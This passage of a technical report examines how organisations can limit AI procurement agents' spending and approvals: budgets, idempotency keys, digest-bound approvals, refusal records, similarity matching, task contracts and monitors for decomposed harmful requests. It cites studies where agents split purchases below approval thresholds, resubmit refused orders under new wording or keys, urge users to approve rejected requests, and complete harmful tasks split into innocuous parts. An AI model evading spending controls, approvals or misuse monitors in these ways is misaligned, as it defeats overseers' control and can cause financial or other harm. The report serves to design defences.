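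The gate depends on sound engineering, and a single gap can defeat it. A procurement agent with a supplier's password, or a browser that has the company's card details saved, could buy things without drawing on the balance. Zhu and Wang assume that no such routes exist, and Wang says the policy guarantee is void if an agent can reach the payment-signing function directly. Companies have to remove these credentials themselves, because the accounting cannot detect a payment that never reaches it.

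The gate also needs an upper limit on an action's cost before allowing it. This limit is easy to set for an order with a fixed price but harder for a call to a language model. Khan's default method is deliberately cautious and reserves four to six times the actual cost, which ties up money that other agents could use. Even a cautious estimate may be too low, because some reasoning models produce billable hidden text that the usual output limit does not cap.

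The need for a single issuer brings back the problem of fresh root grants, because Zhu and Wang's guarantees apply to each root separately. If a finance director issues two overlapping grants of $2,000 from a fund meant to cover only $2,000, both ledgers can balance while the company spends $4,000. The same happens if an agent restarts through a scheduler and receives a new grant with a full budget, as in Case 4.

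Zhu and Wang propose holding the aggregate cap at the issuer, so that each new grant has to draw on a common fund. The company then has to decide which grants share a fund, rather than which requests are the same task. This is usually easier, because a finance department already knows which account pays for office equipment, and an agent can't change the answer by rewording an order or starting a new session. The approach works less well across organisations, where there may be no common issuer to hold the fund.

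### Why a balance does not trigger approval

In Case 2, a shared balance of $2,000 lets all three $450 orders through. The balance correctly falls to $650, but no manager sees the purchase, because each order is below the $500 approval threshold and the total is within budget. The budget limits how much the agent can spend but doesn't determine who must approve the spending.

AESP's sample policy has the same gap. It allows payments of up to 100 units each and 500 units a day. A single payment of 450 would go to a person for review, but five payments of 90 would pass automatically. The daily limit improves on a per-payment limit alone because splitting can't take the agent beyond 500 units in a day, but the agent can still avoid review by splitting a payment smaller than that.

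The company could close the gap by giving the agent a separate allowance of just under $500 for purchases without approval. The first $450 order would pass, and the second would bring the total to $900 and go to a manager. But the same would happen to the two departments' separate orders in Case 5, so the second department would have to wait for an approval that neither order needs. Without a reset, every later purchase would need approval too. A daily reset, similar to banking rules that add up a customer's cash transactions within a day, would limit the inconvenience, but the agent could then spread a purchase over three days.

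The approval rule therefore requires the system to add up purchases that belong together and keep the others separate. A separate allowance for each employee's purchase request would come closer to this, provided that the agent cannot create those requests. The budget would then total the purchases, but the system would still need another criterion to decide which ones to include.

A spending balance is even less effective against the resubmitted order in Case 3. A refused order spends nothing, so the agent has the same balance for the next attempt. The company could instead limit how many times the agent may ask for approval. If each review has a 10% chance of error, as assumed earlier, a cap of three attempts would limit the overall chance of a wrong approval to 27% (1 − 0.9³). But honest requests would also count toward the cap.

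### When honest agents run out

A shared balance can also prevent useful work. In Khan's experiment, the three calls together used 69 units, so a budget of 60 could have covered two of them. The program that locked the balance admitted only one, because it reserved a cautious 31 units for each call and two reservations came to 62. Another version divided the budget equally before starting. Each agent got 20 units but had to reserve 31, so none of the three could run. With a budget of 100, each share rose to 33 and all three agents finished.

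Whether sub-agents share a budget or divide it matters even when estimates are exact. If four sub-agents draw freely on $2,000, the fastest may spend most of it on low-priority orders before the others begin. If each gets $500, a sub-agent that needs $700 has to stop even when the other three need only $100 each. Returning unused money to a common pool, as Ye and Tan do, would help in the second case, but only once the others have finished. Money in quarantine can't return until the uncertain payment is resolved.

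Zhu and Wang point out that a faulty or malicious agent can waste its share on useless work or leave payments unresolved, and their protocol will still count as working correctly because nobody has overspent. They recommend capping how much each child agent may reserve and having a human review cases where large sums stay in quarantine. Those caps apply to each agent separately, so an agent could still draw more from the common fund by creating more children. To prevent this, the children's combined reservations must also stay within the parent's own allocation.

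## Same operation: retries, refused requests and approvals tied to an exact effect

A shared balance limits the cost of a duplicate order but doesn't show that the order is a duplicate. Detecting duplicates requires comparing effects, the changes that actions make in the world. Under the operation criterion, two requests are the same if they would cause the same effect, such as one payment of $480 to one supplier for one delivery. This criterion is very narrow, since two orders for the same new office are different operations if each should lead to its own delivery.

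As well as comparing effects, a system needs to identify which intended purchase each request belongs to, because the two departments' orders in Case 5 can look just like the retry in Case 1.

### Idempotency keys and honest retries

After the lost reply in Case 1, the agent could check the supplier's records before it reorders. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this approach with nine language models and six simulated services, including billing and email. When only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of trials, because they checked first. When the original request was still in transit, they repeated the action in 56% of trials.

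Checking can't solve the second problem in general because a slow request can look the same as a lost one, as with the timed-out payments in the previous section. Li proves that an agent that relies only on checking and always replaces lost requests will also duplicate any request that is slow enough, unless the delay has a known limit. In simulations with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking gave the right result in 84% of trials, and trials took about 50 minutes on average.

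An idempotency key avoids the wait. The agent attaches the same key to the first order and to any retry. The supplier carries out the first order that arrives with that key and answers any later one with the stored result. If the agent keeps resending until it gets a reply, the supplier receives at least one order and acts on only one. When Li let every service accept keys, duplicates of requests in transit fell from 61% to 9% across four models. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry.

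The key is only one of the identifiers attached to an order. Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet*, a design for connecting agents run by different organisations, sets out which ones a sender should reuse:

| Identifier | What it labels | On a retry |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | One logical request, across every system's logs | Reuse |
| Idempotency key | One operation that should happen once | Reuse |
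| Nonce | One signed message | Usually replace |

A "logical request" is what the sender means to ask for, however many messages that takes. The nonce lets a receiver reject a copied message, so the supplier in Case 1 might reject a legitimate retry if the agent reused the nonce. If the agent replaced both the nonce and the idempotency key, the supplier would treat the retry as a new order.

A task can contain several operations. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) gives each intended effect within a task its own operation identifier, which stays the same on a retry. The split purchase in Case 2 would therefore have one task identifier and three operation identifiers.

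### When the requester chooses the key

Idempotency keys rely on the sender to reuse the same key when it retries a request. An agent can make a repeated order look new by choosing another key, and the supplier then has no reason to connect the two orders.

Models also change keys without any such aim. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, gave a model a tool that returned the stored result whenever the model reused an identifier. In a pilot of 17 cases, the tool did not detectably reduce harm, because the model kept giving repeated actions new identifiers. In one version of the test, the tool flagged three repeats of finished work, and the model bypassed all three flags by picking a new identifier. The pilot used one model and one prompt, so other models may do better. Li suggests that the software around the model should keep one key for each intended action and overwrite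 any key the model supplies on a retry.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one checkout protocol requires a key through its ordinary web interface but not through its interface for agent tools. The proposed fix makes the key compulsory and ties it to the caller, the tool, the checkout session and a fingerprint of the request. This prevents a key from being reused for a different request, but a caller could still submit the same purchase twice with different keys. Zhu and Wang likewise warn that a relabelled request can repeat the same effect.

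To stop relabelling, an operation's identity must come from something the agent doesn't control. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system that checks AI-generated workflows before they take effect, ties each payment to the obligation it settles. In its example, an agent tries to pay a hotel deposit again under a new key. The system rejects the payment or sends it for checking, because its records already contain a payment for that deposit. A procurement system could similarly tie each purchase to a line on an employee's purchase request, as long as it looks up the line itself instead of letting the agent fill it in.

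### Turning an order into a digest

A trusted gateway between the agent and the supplier can work out what an order would do without relying on the agent's labels. It reduces the order to a digest, a short code computed from the order's contents. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe a gateway of this kind. Suppose the procurement agent wants to order six chairs for $900, as part of purchase request PR-118. A version of their method, with the purchase request added, would work as follows:

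1. **Check the fields.** The ordering tool has a fixed list of fields, and the gateway refuses a call that contains any others.
2. **Standardise the values.** "$900" and "900 USD" both become an amount of 900.00 and a currency of USD. The supplier's name becomes an account number.
3. **Keep the fields that define the effect.** These include the supplier, goods, quantity, price and delivery address. The gateway adds the purchase request from the company's records and leaves out the agent's explanation that the chairs are urgent.
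4. **Write the fields in a standard order.** The gateway uses a published standard, RFC 8785, which also fixes details such as spacing.
5. **Compute the digest.** A function called SHA-256 turns the resulting text into a 256-bit code.

After the fourth step, the order looks like this:

`{"address":"HQ-2","amount":"900.00","currency":"USD","item":"CH-200","purchase_request":"PR-118","quantity":6,"supplier":"4417","tool":"place_order"}`

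The same text always produces the same digest, and in practice different texts produce different ones. The agent can rewrite its explanation without changing the digest, because the explanation isn't part of that text. If the price drops to $899, the new digest has no visible resemblance to the old one, so digests can't show that two orders are similar.

The hardest decision is which fields to keep. Trofimov and Novikov examined 30 cases in which an agent did harm while recovering from partly completed work. They compared the agent's later actions with its earlier ones using three sets of fields. The strictest set would have matched every harmful action in 14 cases, and the loosest in 18. In one task, the agent saved copies of the same address under new names. Only the loosest set matched these, because it ignored the name and street and so treated any two new addresses as the same. All three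 sets would also have matched necessary actions in 30 cases, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it.

Leaving out the purchase request would create a similar problem in Case 5. The two departments' orders could have the same digest, and a gateway that removed duplicates would send only one. Including the purchase request keeps the orders separate, and the retry in Case 1 still matches the original.

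Adding a time limit is a less reliable way to separate repeats from new purchases. The tools in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) compute a key from selected fields and, by default, return the earlier result if the same key appears within 24 hours. If those fields omit the purchase request, the second department in Case 5 gets the first department's confirmation and no delivery. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead includes the agent's identifier and a block of time in the key. If the blocks last an hour and the system recomputes the key for each attempt, an order at 9:59 and its retry at 10:01 get different keys. The same order from a new agent would also get a different key.

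The original order can also take effect after its key expires. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an expired key does not justify a retry. The supplier may have deleted the key but still be about to deliver the goods.

### An approval for one exact action

The digest can also limit an approval to what the approver saw. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the gateway stores the $900 order and gives the agent only a reference number. It then shows the manager the stored order's details on a card. The manager approves on a phone, which signs a message containing the digest. When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and places the stored order. If the agent sends different details, the gateway returns an error and orders nothing.

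In simulations, approvals that covered a whole run or session let altered and repeated actions through every time, while approvals tied to the digest let none through. Kodathala and colleagues also had 15 language models act as approvers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. These results support building the card from the order itself, but they don't show how well human approvers would do.

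European payment law has a related rule, known as dynamic linking. A regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) requires the authentication code for a remote payment to be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to, and to become invalid if either changes. The rule doesn't cover the rest of the purchase, so the same supplier could receive the same $900 for different goods or a delivery to another address. The digest also covers the goods and the delivery address.

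For batches, the payment rule requires authentication to be specific to the total amount and the payees. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, quotes this provision in its published questions and answers. If the three $450 orders in Case 2 arrived as one batch, the payer would have to authenticate $1,350, but the provision wouldn't help if the orders arrived separately.

Hong tested what happens when a delivery address or a ticket's assignee changes after approval. Neither of the two systems tested carried out the altered action. After the address change, the AZOWL component asked for a new approval under the same task identifier. This is sensible because the change creates a new operation within the same task. Hong used simulated services and ran each condition once per system, so the results show that the checks can work but provide little evidence of their reliability.

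If the supplier's reply gets lost after the agent has used a single-use approval, the agent should look up the original operation instead of asking for another approval. In Hong's tests, both systems recovered the receipt with a single lookup when the service supported lookups, and otherwise stopped and left the matter to a person. Neither case led to a duplicate delivery.

All of this requires the gateway to hold the action until the approver decides. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested several popular agent frameworks and reported that, in all four designs with an approval step, an action running alongside that step could go ahead before the person answered. In LangGraph, one of these frameworks, a step that acted before asking for approval acted again afterwards, because the framework restarted the whole step.

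### What to remember after a refusal

Xu recommends checking the original request after a timeout, because its outcome is unknown, but does not recommend retrying automatically after an explicit refusal of authorisation. Agents often retry refused requests anyway. In tests of *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls against rules, one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. When the system explained its refusals, this fell to 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct actions.

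Some of these retries are legitimate because the agent has supplied whatever was missing, such as a user's confirmation. Across all the models tested, explanations raised the share of refused actions that agents later completed properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. A system that permanently blocked every refused action would prevent these completions.

In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) studied browser agents misled by web pages into requesting access their users had never asked for. Before the agent started, a gate at the receiving service fixed the exact permissions in the user's task, then compared each request with them. The gate rejected all 103 requests the agents sent in 70 runs. It allowed the action in all 73 control runs in which the user's task named it.

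This gate doesn't need to keep a record of refusals, because it applies the same test every time and a repeated request has no better chance of passing than the first. Human review does need one, because repeated attempts raise the chance of a wrong approval, as in Case 3.

Kodathala and colleagues' gateway merges identical retries, so a manager sees one pending question instead of five copies. It also allows only one pending approval per session and locks out the requester after three refusals. In simulations with an imperfect approver, persistent requesters eventually got approval in every trial without these limits and in 45–60% of trials with them. The rates depend on how often the approver is assumed to make mistakes, but they suggest that limiting attempts is not enough.

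The next approver should also see a record of the refusal, with the standardised order, the digest, the purchase request, the reason and the name of whoever refused. The digest alone would identify only exact repeats. The record should also appear when the user makes the request personally. In 49 of Hossen's 53 runs with access grants and the gate, the agent told the user in its final report to approve the request the gate had just rejected.

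The record must also outlast the session. *ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, stores refused effects by action type and target. It handles exact repeats with fixed rules and sends less certain matches for closer review. But it keeps these records only for the current session, so a new session would have no record of the refusal in Case 3.

Approvals and refusals need different matching rules. The digest that Kodathala and colleagues use for approvals covers the agent and session too, so another agent can't use the approval. If a company used that digest to remember refusals, the same order from a new agent would look new. The refusal record should therefore leave those fields out:

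| Change to the $900 order | Earlier approval | Earlier refusal |
|---|---|---|
| New explanation | Still covers it | Still applies |
| New agent or session | Does not cover it | Still applies |
| New price, goods, supplier or address | Does not cover it | Needs a new decision that takes the refusal into account |

Approvals and refusals are matched differently because an approval that matches too broadly allows something nobody approved, while a refusal that matches too narrowly lets the agent try again.

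New evidence can also justify a new decision even when the order is unchanged. If a manager refused the chairs because a quote was missing, supplying the quote should reopen the request. In Hossen's design, if the gate refuses an action the user wants, the user can restate the task and name the exact permission. The agent shouldn't be able to do this on the user's behalf.

How long a refusal lasts should depend on its reason. A refusal for lack of funds might last until the next budget, and one based on the supplier's reliability might last until someone reviews the supplier. Other refusals could last as long as the purchase request stays open. A 24-hour limit would let an agent resubmit the same order the next day, while a permanent refusal not tied to the purchase request might block a reasonable order a year later. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*,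 part of European payment law, is a useful precedent. It requires a provider to alert the payer before a block on a payment instrument becomes permanent, and to offer a secure way to regain its use.

### Where exact matching fails

Exact matching works well for Case 1. The two $480 orders have the same purchase request and contents, so the gateway can give them the same idempotency key even if the agent supplies a different key.

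Exact matching doesn't solve Case 2, because it can keep orders apart or discard duplicates but can't add up their amounts. If the gateway treats the three $450 orders as separate operations, each stays below the approval threshold. If the orders are identical and the gateway treats them as repeats, it places only one and the company is two items short. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a cumulative limit stopped split payments that approval rules for individual payments had let through.

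In Case 3, exact matching links the new $900 order to the refusal record if the agent changes only its explanation and identifiers. If the agent lowers the price by a dollar or chooses a similar chair, the digest changes and the match fails. The gateway can still find the earlier refusal through the purchase request, but deciding whether the new order is a resubmission requires comparing the contents of the two orders.

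## Same content: comparing the wording and the facts of two requests

The content criterion assigns two requests to the same task if they ask for similar enough things. This could catch near matches that digests miss, such as a refused order for six chairs resubmitted at a price one dollar lower. A system can compare the wording of the requests, have a language model judge them, or check a list of facts that define the task.

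### Measuring similarity

To compare wording, a system usually turns each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model that produces embeddings has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If u and v are the embeddings of two requests, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Here u · v multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u when drawn as an arrow. The score is 1 if the two arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system treats two requests as the same if their score reaches a threshold, such as 0.9.

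A small edit usually changes the score only slightly. This helps when an agent rewords an order, but a small edit can also change what the order is for.

### Wrong matches in semantic caches

Much of the evidence on this kind of matching comes from semantic caches, which save a language model's answers and reuse them for later questions that are similar enough. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Which city is Canada's capital?" and "What is the capital of Canada?", which should share an answer. Researchers can measure wrong matches by checking whether the saved answer is right for the new question.

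Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, tested fixed thresholds on about 210,000 requests:

| Threshold | Chat prompts: answers reused | Chat prompts: wrong answers | Search queries: answers reused | Search queries: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

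All percentages are shares of all requests. A human check showed that many high-similarity matches labelled as wrong in the benchmarks were good, so the true error rates are lower. Even so, a threshold strict enough to avoid most errors also misses most of the matches. In one of the paper's examples, one customer asks how to pause a subscription and another asks how to cancel one. The questions are very similar but need different answers.

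Purchase orders may be especially easy to mistake for one another, because they tend to follow a template. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested GPTCache, an open-source cache with a fixed similarity threshold, on shopping instructions that had the same structure but named different items. The paper reports that every answer GPTCache reused was wrong.

Comparing the verbs separately doesn't solve this. Xin and Abouelseoud tried it and could not distinguish "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio". In procurement, nearly every request would have the same verb anyway.

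Schroeder and colleagues replace the single threshold with a separate rule for each stored question. Their cache, vCache, learns from earlier matches how likely the stored answer is to be right at a given similarity. If that probability is p and the operator accepts an error rate of δ, the cache calls the language model with a probability of at least

τ = 1 − δ / (1 − p)

and otherwise reuses the stored answer. (If the formula gives a negative number, the cache can always reuse the answer.) The chance of a wrong answer is then at most (1 − τ)(1 − p) = δ. With p at 95% and δ at 1%, for example, the cache may reuse the answer a fifth of the time.

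This guarantee would be hard to apply to refused orders. It assumes that requests arrive independently from one unchanging distribution, but an agent trying to get around a refusal would choose each new wording in response to the last result. The method also needs several examples for each stored question, and a refused order may come back only once. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that vCache reuses an answer only after collecting at least four labelled matches for it. Across three sets of queries, 33–64% of decisions involved an answer with fewer than four.

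The guarantee also depends on where the labels come from. In *Many Steps into One* (2026), a reimplementation of vCache limited disagreement with the language model, but 62–92% of the answers it reused were wrong because the model was usually wrong. If a company used a language model to label resubmissions, the guarantee would cover agreement with that model, not whether the labels were correct.

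### When wording and meaning diverge

Embeddings can also miss a match because the wording has changed, a problem known as surface-form bias. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, searched for the originals of 500 reworded competition mathematics problems in a collection of 117,088 problems, including decoys that kept the wording but changed the mathematics. With heavy rewording, neither of the two embedding models tested ever ranked the original first. One model ranked the original in the top ten for 55% of problems, and the other did so for 21%.

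In one case, a problem with a single inequality reversed scored 0.860, while an equivalent problem with renamed variables scored 0.821. Any threshold that accepted the equivalent would also accept the reversed problem. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that no threshold can accept a right match and exclude a wrong one that scores at least as high. They add that if an embedding loses the detail that distinguishes the two, no better way of comparing embeddings can recover it.

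The decoys make the mathematics test deliberately hard, but an evasive agent would also choose its wording deliberately. Rashid and Kellis also ran a test without decoys, using 336 records of simulated household tasks. They searched for records that followed the same procedure as a new instruction, such as heating an object and putting it away. The best of three embedding models ranked a correct match first only 11.0% of the time when the match had to involve a different object and a different container. Random choice would have succeeded 14.1% of the time, so the models were matching the names of things more than the procedure.

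For purchases, sensitivity to names is partly useful, because a different item usually means a different purchase. But it lets an agent easily lower the score by calling the chairs "meeting-room seating".

### Language models as judges

A language model can read both requests and judge whether they match. Since each comparison requires a model call, a system can use embeddings to find likely matches and have the model check only those. *AutoTailor* (Cao, Szekeres and Faisal, 2026) uses this design to remove duplicate tools for web agents. If the descriptions of two tools in the same group have a similarity score above 0.80, a language model compares the tools' descriptions, steps and code.

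To measure how much judges help, Rashid and Kellis gave three language models the ten highest-ranked candidates for each search and had each model pick the best match. Their figures imply that, with candidates from the better embedding model, the most accurate judge chose the original for about 25% of heavily reworded mathematics problems and the least accurate for about 3%. In 45% of cases the original was not among the ten candidates, so no judge could have chosen it.

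The judges did better on household tasks, where they closed 43–76% of the gap between how often a correct record was in the top ten and how often one was in first place. The best judge on household tasks had trailed in mathematics, so a company would need to test a judge on its own orders. None of the three judges was among the strongest models available, and newer models may do better.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, come closer to asking whether two pieces of agent work are the same. Their judge reads two complete runs of an agent and decides whether they reached the same outcome. They repeated each task and used the share of repeat runs that matched the original to predict whether the original had succeeded. This share was often among the best predictors they tested, which suggests that the judge's verdicts are informative but doesn't measure how often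 the judge is right.

Small specialised models are cheaper, but their accuracy varies widely. Xin and Abouelseoud used one to check uncertain cache matches by reading the new question alongside the stored answer. On search queries, depending on the settings, 21–50% of the matches it approved were wrong and 33–74% of those it rejected were valid. Training it on labelled examples from the same source improved results on all three benchmarks but worsened them on one company's customer-support messages, where the share of valid matches had risen from 1% in the training period to 5% in the test period. A procurement system could face a similar shift when a company opens an office and starts placing many related orders.

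Judges also read text that the agent may have written to influence them, so they should compare the gateway's own records of the two orders. Likewise, a human approver should see the stored order instead of the agent's description.

### Task contracts

Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, start from the facts that define a task instead of its wording. They record these in a task contract, which a program can check. The contract has three parts:

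- **Protected facts (P)**, such as the amount and currency of a payment.
- **Protected relations (R)**, such as which payee an invoice names.
- **The authorised outcome (Q)**, which defines what completing the task means.

An altered version z′ is the same task as the original z when all three are unchanged:

SameTask(z, z′) ⇔ P(z′) = P(z) and R(z′) = R(z) and Q(z′) ≡ Q(z).

The symbol ≡ means that both versions accept the same outcomes, even if they describe them differently. In the paper's main example, an agent has to pay an invoice to payee A:

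| Change | Same task? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a note telling the agent to pay B | Yes | The correct payee is still A |
| The invoice's trusted payee becomes B | No | A protected relation has changed |
| The usual payment route fails, but an approved backup works | Yes | Only the plan has changed |

Shahriyar and colleagues designed contracts for security tests in which researchers change an agent's surroundings and see whether it misbehaves. If the change alters the task, the result no longer shows how the agent handles the original task. The contract therefore also checks that the altered version is well formed, that the test's rules permit the change, and that the agent can still complete the task by an approved route.

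The researchers built 96 tasks involving email, payments, calendars and access control, and used 32 for development and 64 for testing. Each test task had 28 versions: the original, 13 harmless edits, 10 hostile notes, 2 changes to the task itself and 2 broken versions. Four language models ran all 1,792 versions under two prompts, or 14,336 runs in total.

The study then compared the contracts with thresholds based on four embedding models, with each threshold set to admit 95% of the harmless edits in the development tasks. On the test tasks, the thresholds admitted 75–100% of the edits that changed the task, such as a new payee, and rejected 24–45% of the hostile notes that left it unchanged. These figures come from a measure that compares the two texts piece by piece. With cosine similarity instead, one model rejected 57% of the notes.

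The thresholds made both errors because adding a note can change an embedding more than replacing a payee's name does. A stricter threshold did not fix this. With one model, the stricter threshold rejected all 640 hostile notes but still admitted 32 of the 128 task changes.

These errors affected the security results. Under one threshold, a model from Mistral appeared vulnerable on all 64 tasks. When the researchers also applied the contract, the number fell to 26, because on the other 38 tasks every successful attack involved a changed task. The threshold had also hidden some genuine attacks. With the contract alone, the model was vulnerable on 48 tasks.

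The study counts a threshold as wrong whenever it disagrees with the contract, and the researchers wrote both the contracts and the edits. The results are good evidence that thresholds can miss decisive facts, but they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

### Why replaying a solution is not enough

Another possible test of sameness is to save the steps that completed the original task and replay them to see whether they still work. Shahriyar and colleagues tried this on 96 versions of 16 simpler tasks, each with a main route and an approved backup. Replay failed on 32 of the 64 valid versions because the main route was unavailable or renamed, although the backup still worked. Replay also succeeded on 16 versions that had changed the task by accepting an extra recipient.

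*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) assesses coding agents against a graph of known routes, made by merging several successful runs of a task. It treats equivalent actions, such as the same search with two different tools, as one step. The graph accommodates more variation than a single saved solution, but it may still lack a valid route that no earlier run used.

The same problem would affect an enforcement system that compared agents' steps. An agent whose purchase was refused on a supplier's website might place the same order by email. The steps would differ, but the company would still be buying the same goods.

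### From test cases to live requests

Contracts need some changes before they can be used for enforcement. In the study, the researchers know the original task and compare each altered version with it, but a live system may have only two requests, both written by agents. The system must therefore take the protected facts from records that the agents can't edit, such as the supplier's account number and the employee's purchase request. Shahriyar and colleagues did not test contracts in live systems, and they leave long-term memory and work among several agents to future research.

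The weakness of similarity thresholds probably applies to agent requests too. A payee or an amount is only a few characters in a long order, and the agent can add or remove text around it. A threshold can also link very different requests through a chain of close matches, whereas contracts group requests consistently because they rely on equality.

However, strict equality on every detail is the wrong rule for resubmissions. A contract that protects the price would fail to match two requests whose prices differ by one dollar, just as a digest would. A company needs a separate contract for resubmissions that leaves out details an agent could change while still trying to make the same purchase.

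Suppose that in Case 3 a manager refuses a $900 order for six chairs under purchase request PR-118. A new agent then requests "meeting-room seating" from another supplier for $880 under the same request. An embedding threshold might miss the rewording, and a judge would probably do better but could still miss it. A suitable contract would protect the purchase request line, the category of goods and the delivery site, but not the price, supplier or description, so it would link the new order to the refusal.

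The contract would miss the resubmission if the agent could attach the order to a different purchase request. A similarity search could provide a second check, but the chance of a false match grows with the number of refusals searched. If each unrelated refusal had an independent 1% chance of matching by mistake, comparing an order with 50 of them would produce at least one false match 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Using lineage to narrow the search to five refusals would reduce this to 5%. Some false matches would remain, so a similarity match should prompt a review instead of blocking the order automatically.

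In Case 5, if the two departments' orders have identical wording, their cosine similarity is 1, so any threshold will merge them. A judge that sees only the text can't tell them apart either. A contract can keep the orders separate if it includes the purchase request, as the digest does.

Identical content doesn't prove that two requests belong to the same task, because two people can need the same thing, and one person can need it again next week. The requesters' permissions can also differ. *Safety as Computation* (2026) proves that, for any similarity threshold below 1, a cache shared by several customers can give one customer an answer based on personal data that the customer has no right to use. That answer may closely resemble one the customer is allowed to see.

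### Who writes the contract

Someone has to decide which facts matter, and that choice can change the result. Shahriyar and colleagues applied three contracts to the same 192 versions of their simpler tasks. A contract that accepted only the main route admitted 64 versions, and one that also accepted the backup route admitted 80. A third, which ignored the recipient, admitted 128.

For routine actions, the people responsible for the limit can write one contract for each type of action. A finance department could define what makes two purchases the same, and an IT department could do this for access requests. Ordering and payment tools already have fixed fields, so writing these contracts would mostly mean choosing which fields to protect. The agent making the request shouldn't help choose them, because it could leave out the one that links its order to an earlier refusal.

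Less structured requests need more interpretation. SafeCache, a design in *Beyond Query Similarity* (2026), extracts the safety conditions that a stored answer depends on and checks whether they still hold for a new request. It blocks direct reuse if the new request clearly conflicts with those conditions, and can call for further checks if the result is unclear. Similarly, a procurement system could have a language model draft a contract from a manager's instructions. The manager should confirm the draft before work begins, since the model might omit the decisive fact.

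This becomes harder with an open-ended instruction such as "get the new office ready". Shahriyar and colleagues acknowledge that contracts do not provide the correct definition of a task, and suggest that broader uses may need clarification from the user or human judgement. A manager could list the expected purchases in advance, but the agent may later find that the office also needs a printer and a cleaning service. A contract can check each order, but the orders have no item, price or supplier in common and are parts of the same task only because they serve the manager's goal.

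## Same purpose: harmless-looking requests that add up to one goal

Under the purpose criterion, two requests belong to the same task if they serve the same goal. Requests for the chairs, the printer and the cleaning service for a new office would therefore count as one task. Most research on grouping requests by purpose comes from AI safety, where the goal is harmful and someone splits the work so that no single request looks dangerous. The resulting methods are designed to detect harm, so they are harder to apply when an agent is only evading a spending limit.

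### A goal that no single request achieves

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal definition of decomposition for a sequence of requests q₁ to qₖ and a goal h:

q₁, …, qₖ together ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i.

The symbol ⊨ means "achieves", so the requests achieve the goal together but none achieves it alone. Pramod and colleagues apply the definition to harmful goals, but the formula works for any goal. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who splits a robotics project into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An agent that hands each question to a different sub-agent is delegating in the ordinary way, and its requests have the same form as those in an attack.

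The definition covers whether a set of requests achieves a goal, but not which requests belong in the set. If the agent also orders stationery for another branch, the enlarged set still equips the new office. Counting only the requests that the goal depends on would exclude too much. If the agent orders a printer and a spare, the office would still have a printer if either order were dropped, so neither would count. A system therefore has to judge what each request is for.

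A checker that reads one request at a time cannot detect that harmless-looking requests add up to one goal. It judges each request the same way regardless of the others, so if it allows every part of a task when honest agents ask, it also allows every part when an attacker asks. To stop the attacker, it would have to block at least one of those requests, and it would then block the same request in honest work.

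Testing this fairly takes some care, because many harmful tasks don't split into parts that look harmless and still work. For DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful agent tasks, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, set four requirements:

- The whole task is clearly harmful.
- It takes several steps that depend on each other.
- Each step looks harmless on its own.
- A weak model without safety training cannot complete the whole task. Otherwise an attacker could use that model and would have no reason to split the work.

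The researchers cleared the agent's conversation history between steps but kept its changes to files and databases. Six of the seven agents they tested, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88–96% of the tasks when given them whole. When given the same tasks in parts, these agents refused at least one part in only 6–17% of them. They fully completed 43–68% of the split tasks, compared with at most 3% of the whole ones. Three guard models (language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe) judged about 97% of the individual parts harmless. That figure is high partly because the researchers wanted parts that looked harmless, and it doesn't show how many real tasks could be split this way.

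### Rereading the conversation

A stateful monitor judges a request together with earlier ones. The simplest kind is a sequential monitor, which rereads all the requests so far whenever a new one arrives. After request t, it gives the sequence q₁, …, qₜ a suspicion score and raises a flag if the score reaches a threshold. A request to rebuild a company's login page could be part of a website migration, but it is more suspicious after a request for a password-reset email to one of that company's employees.

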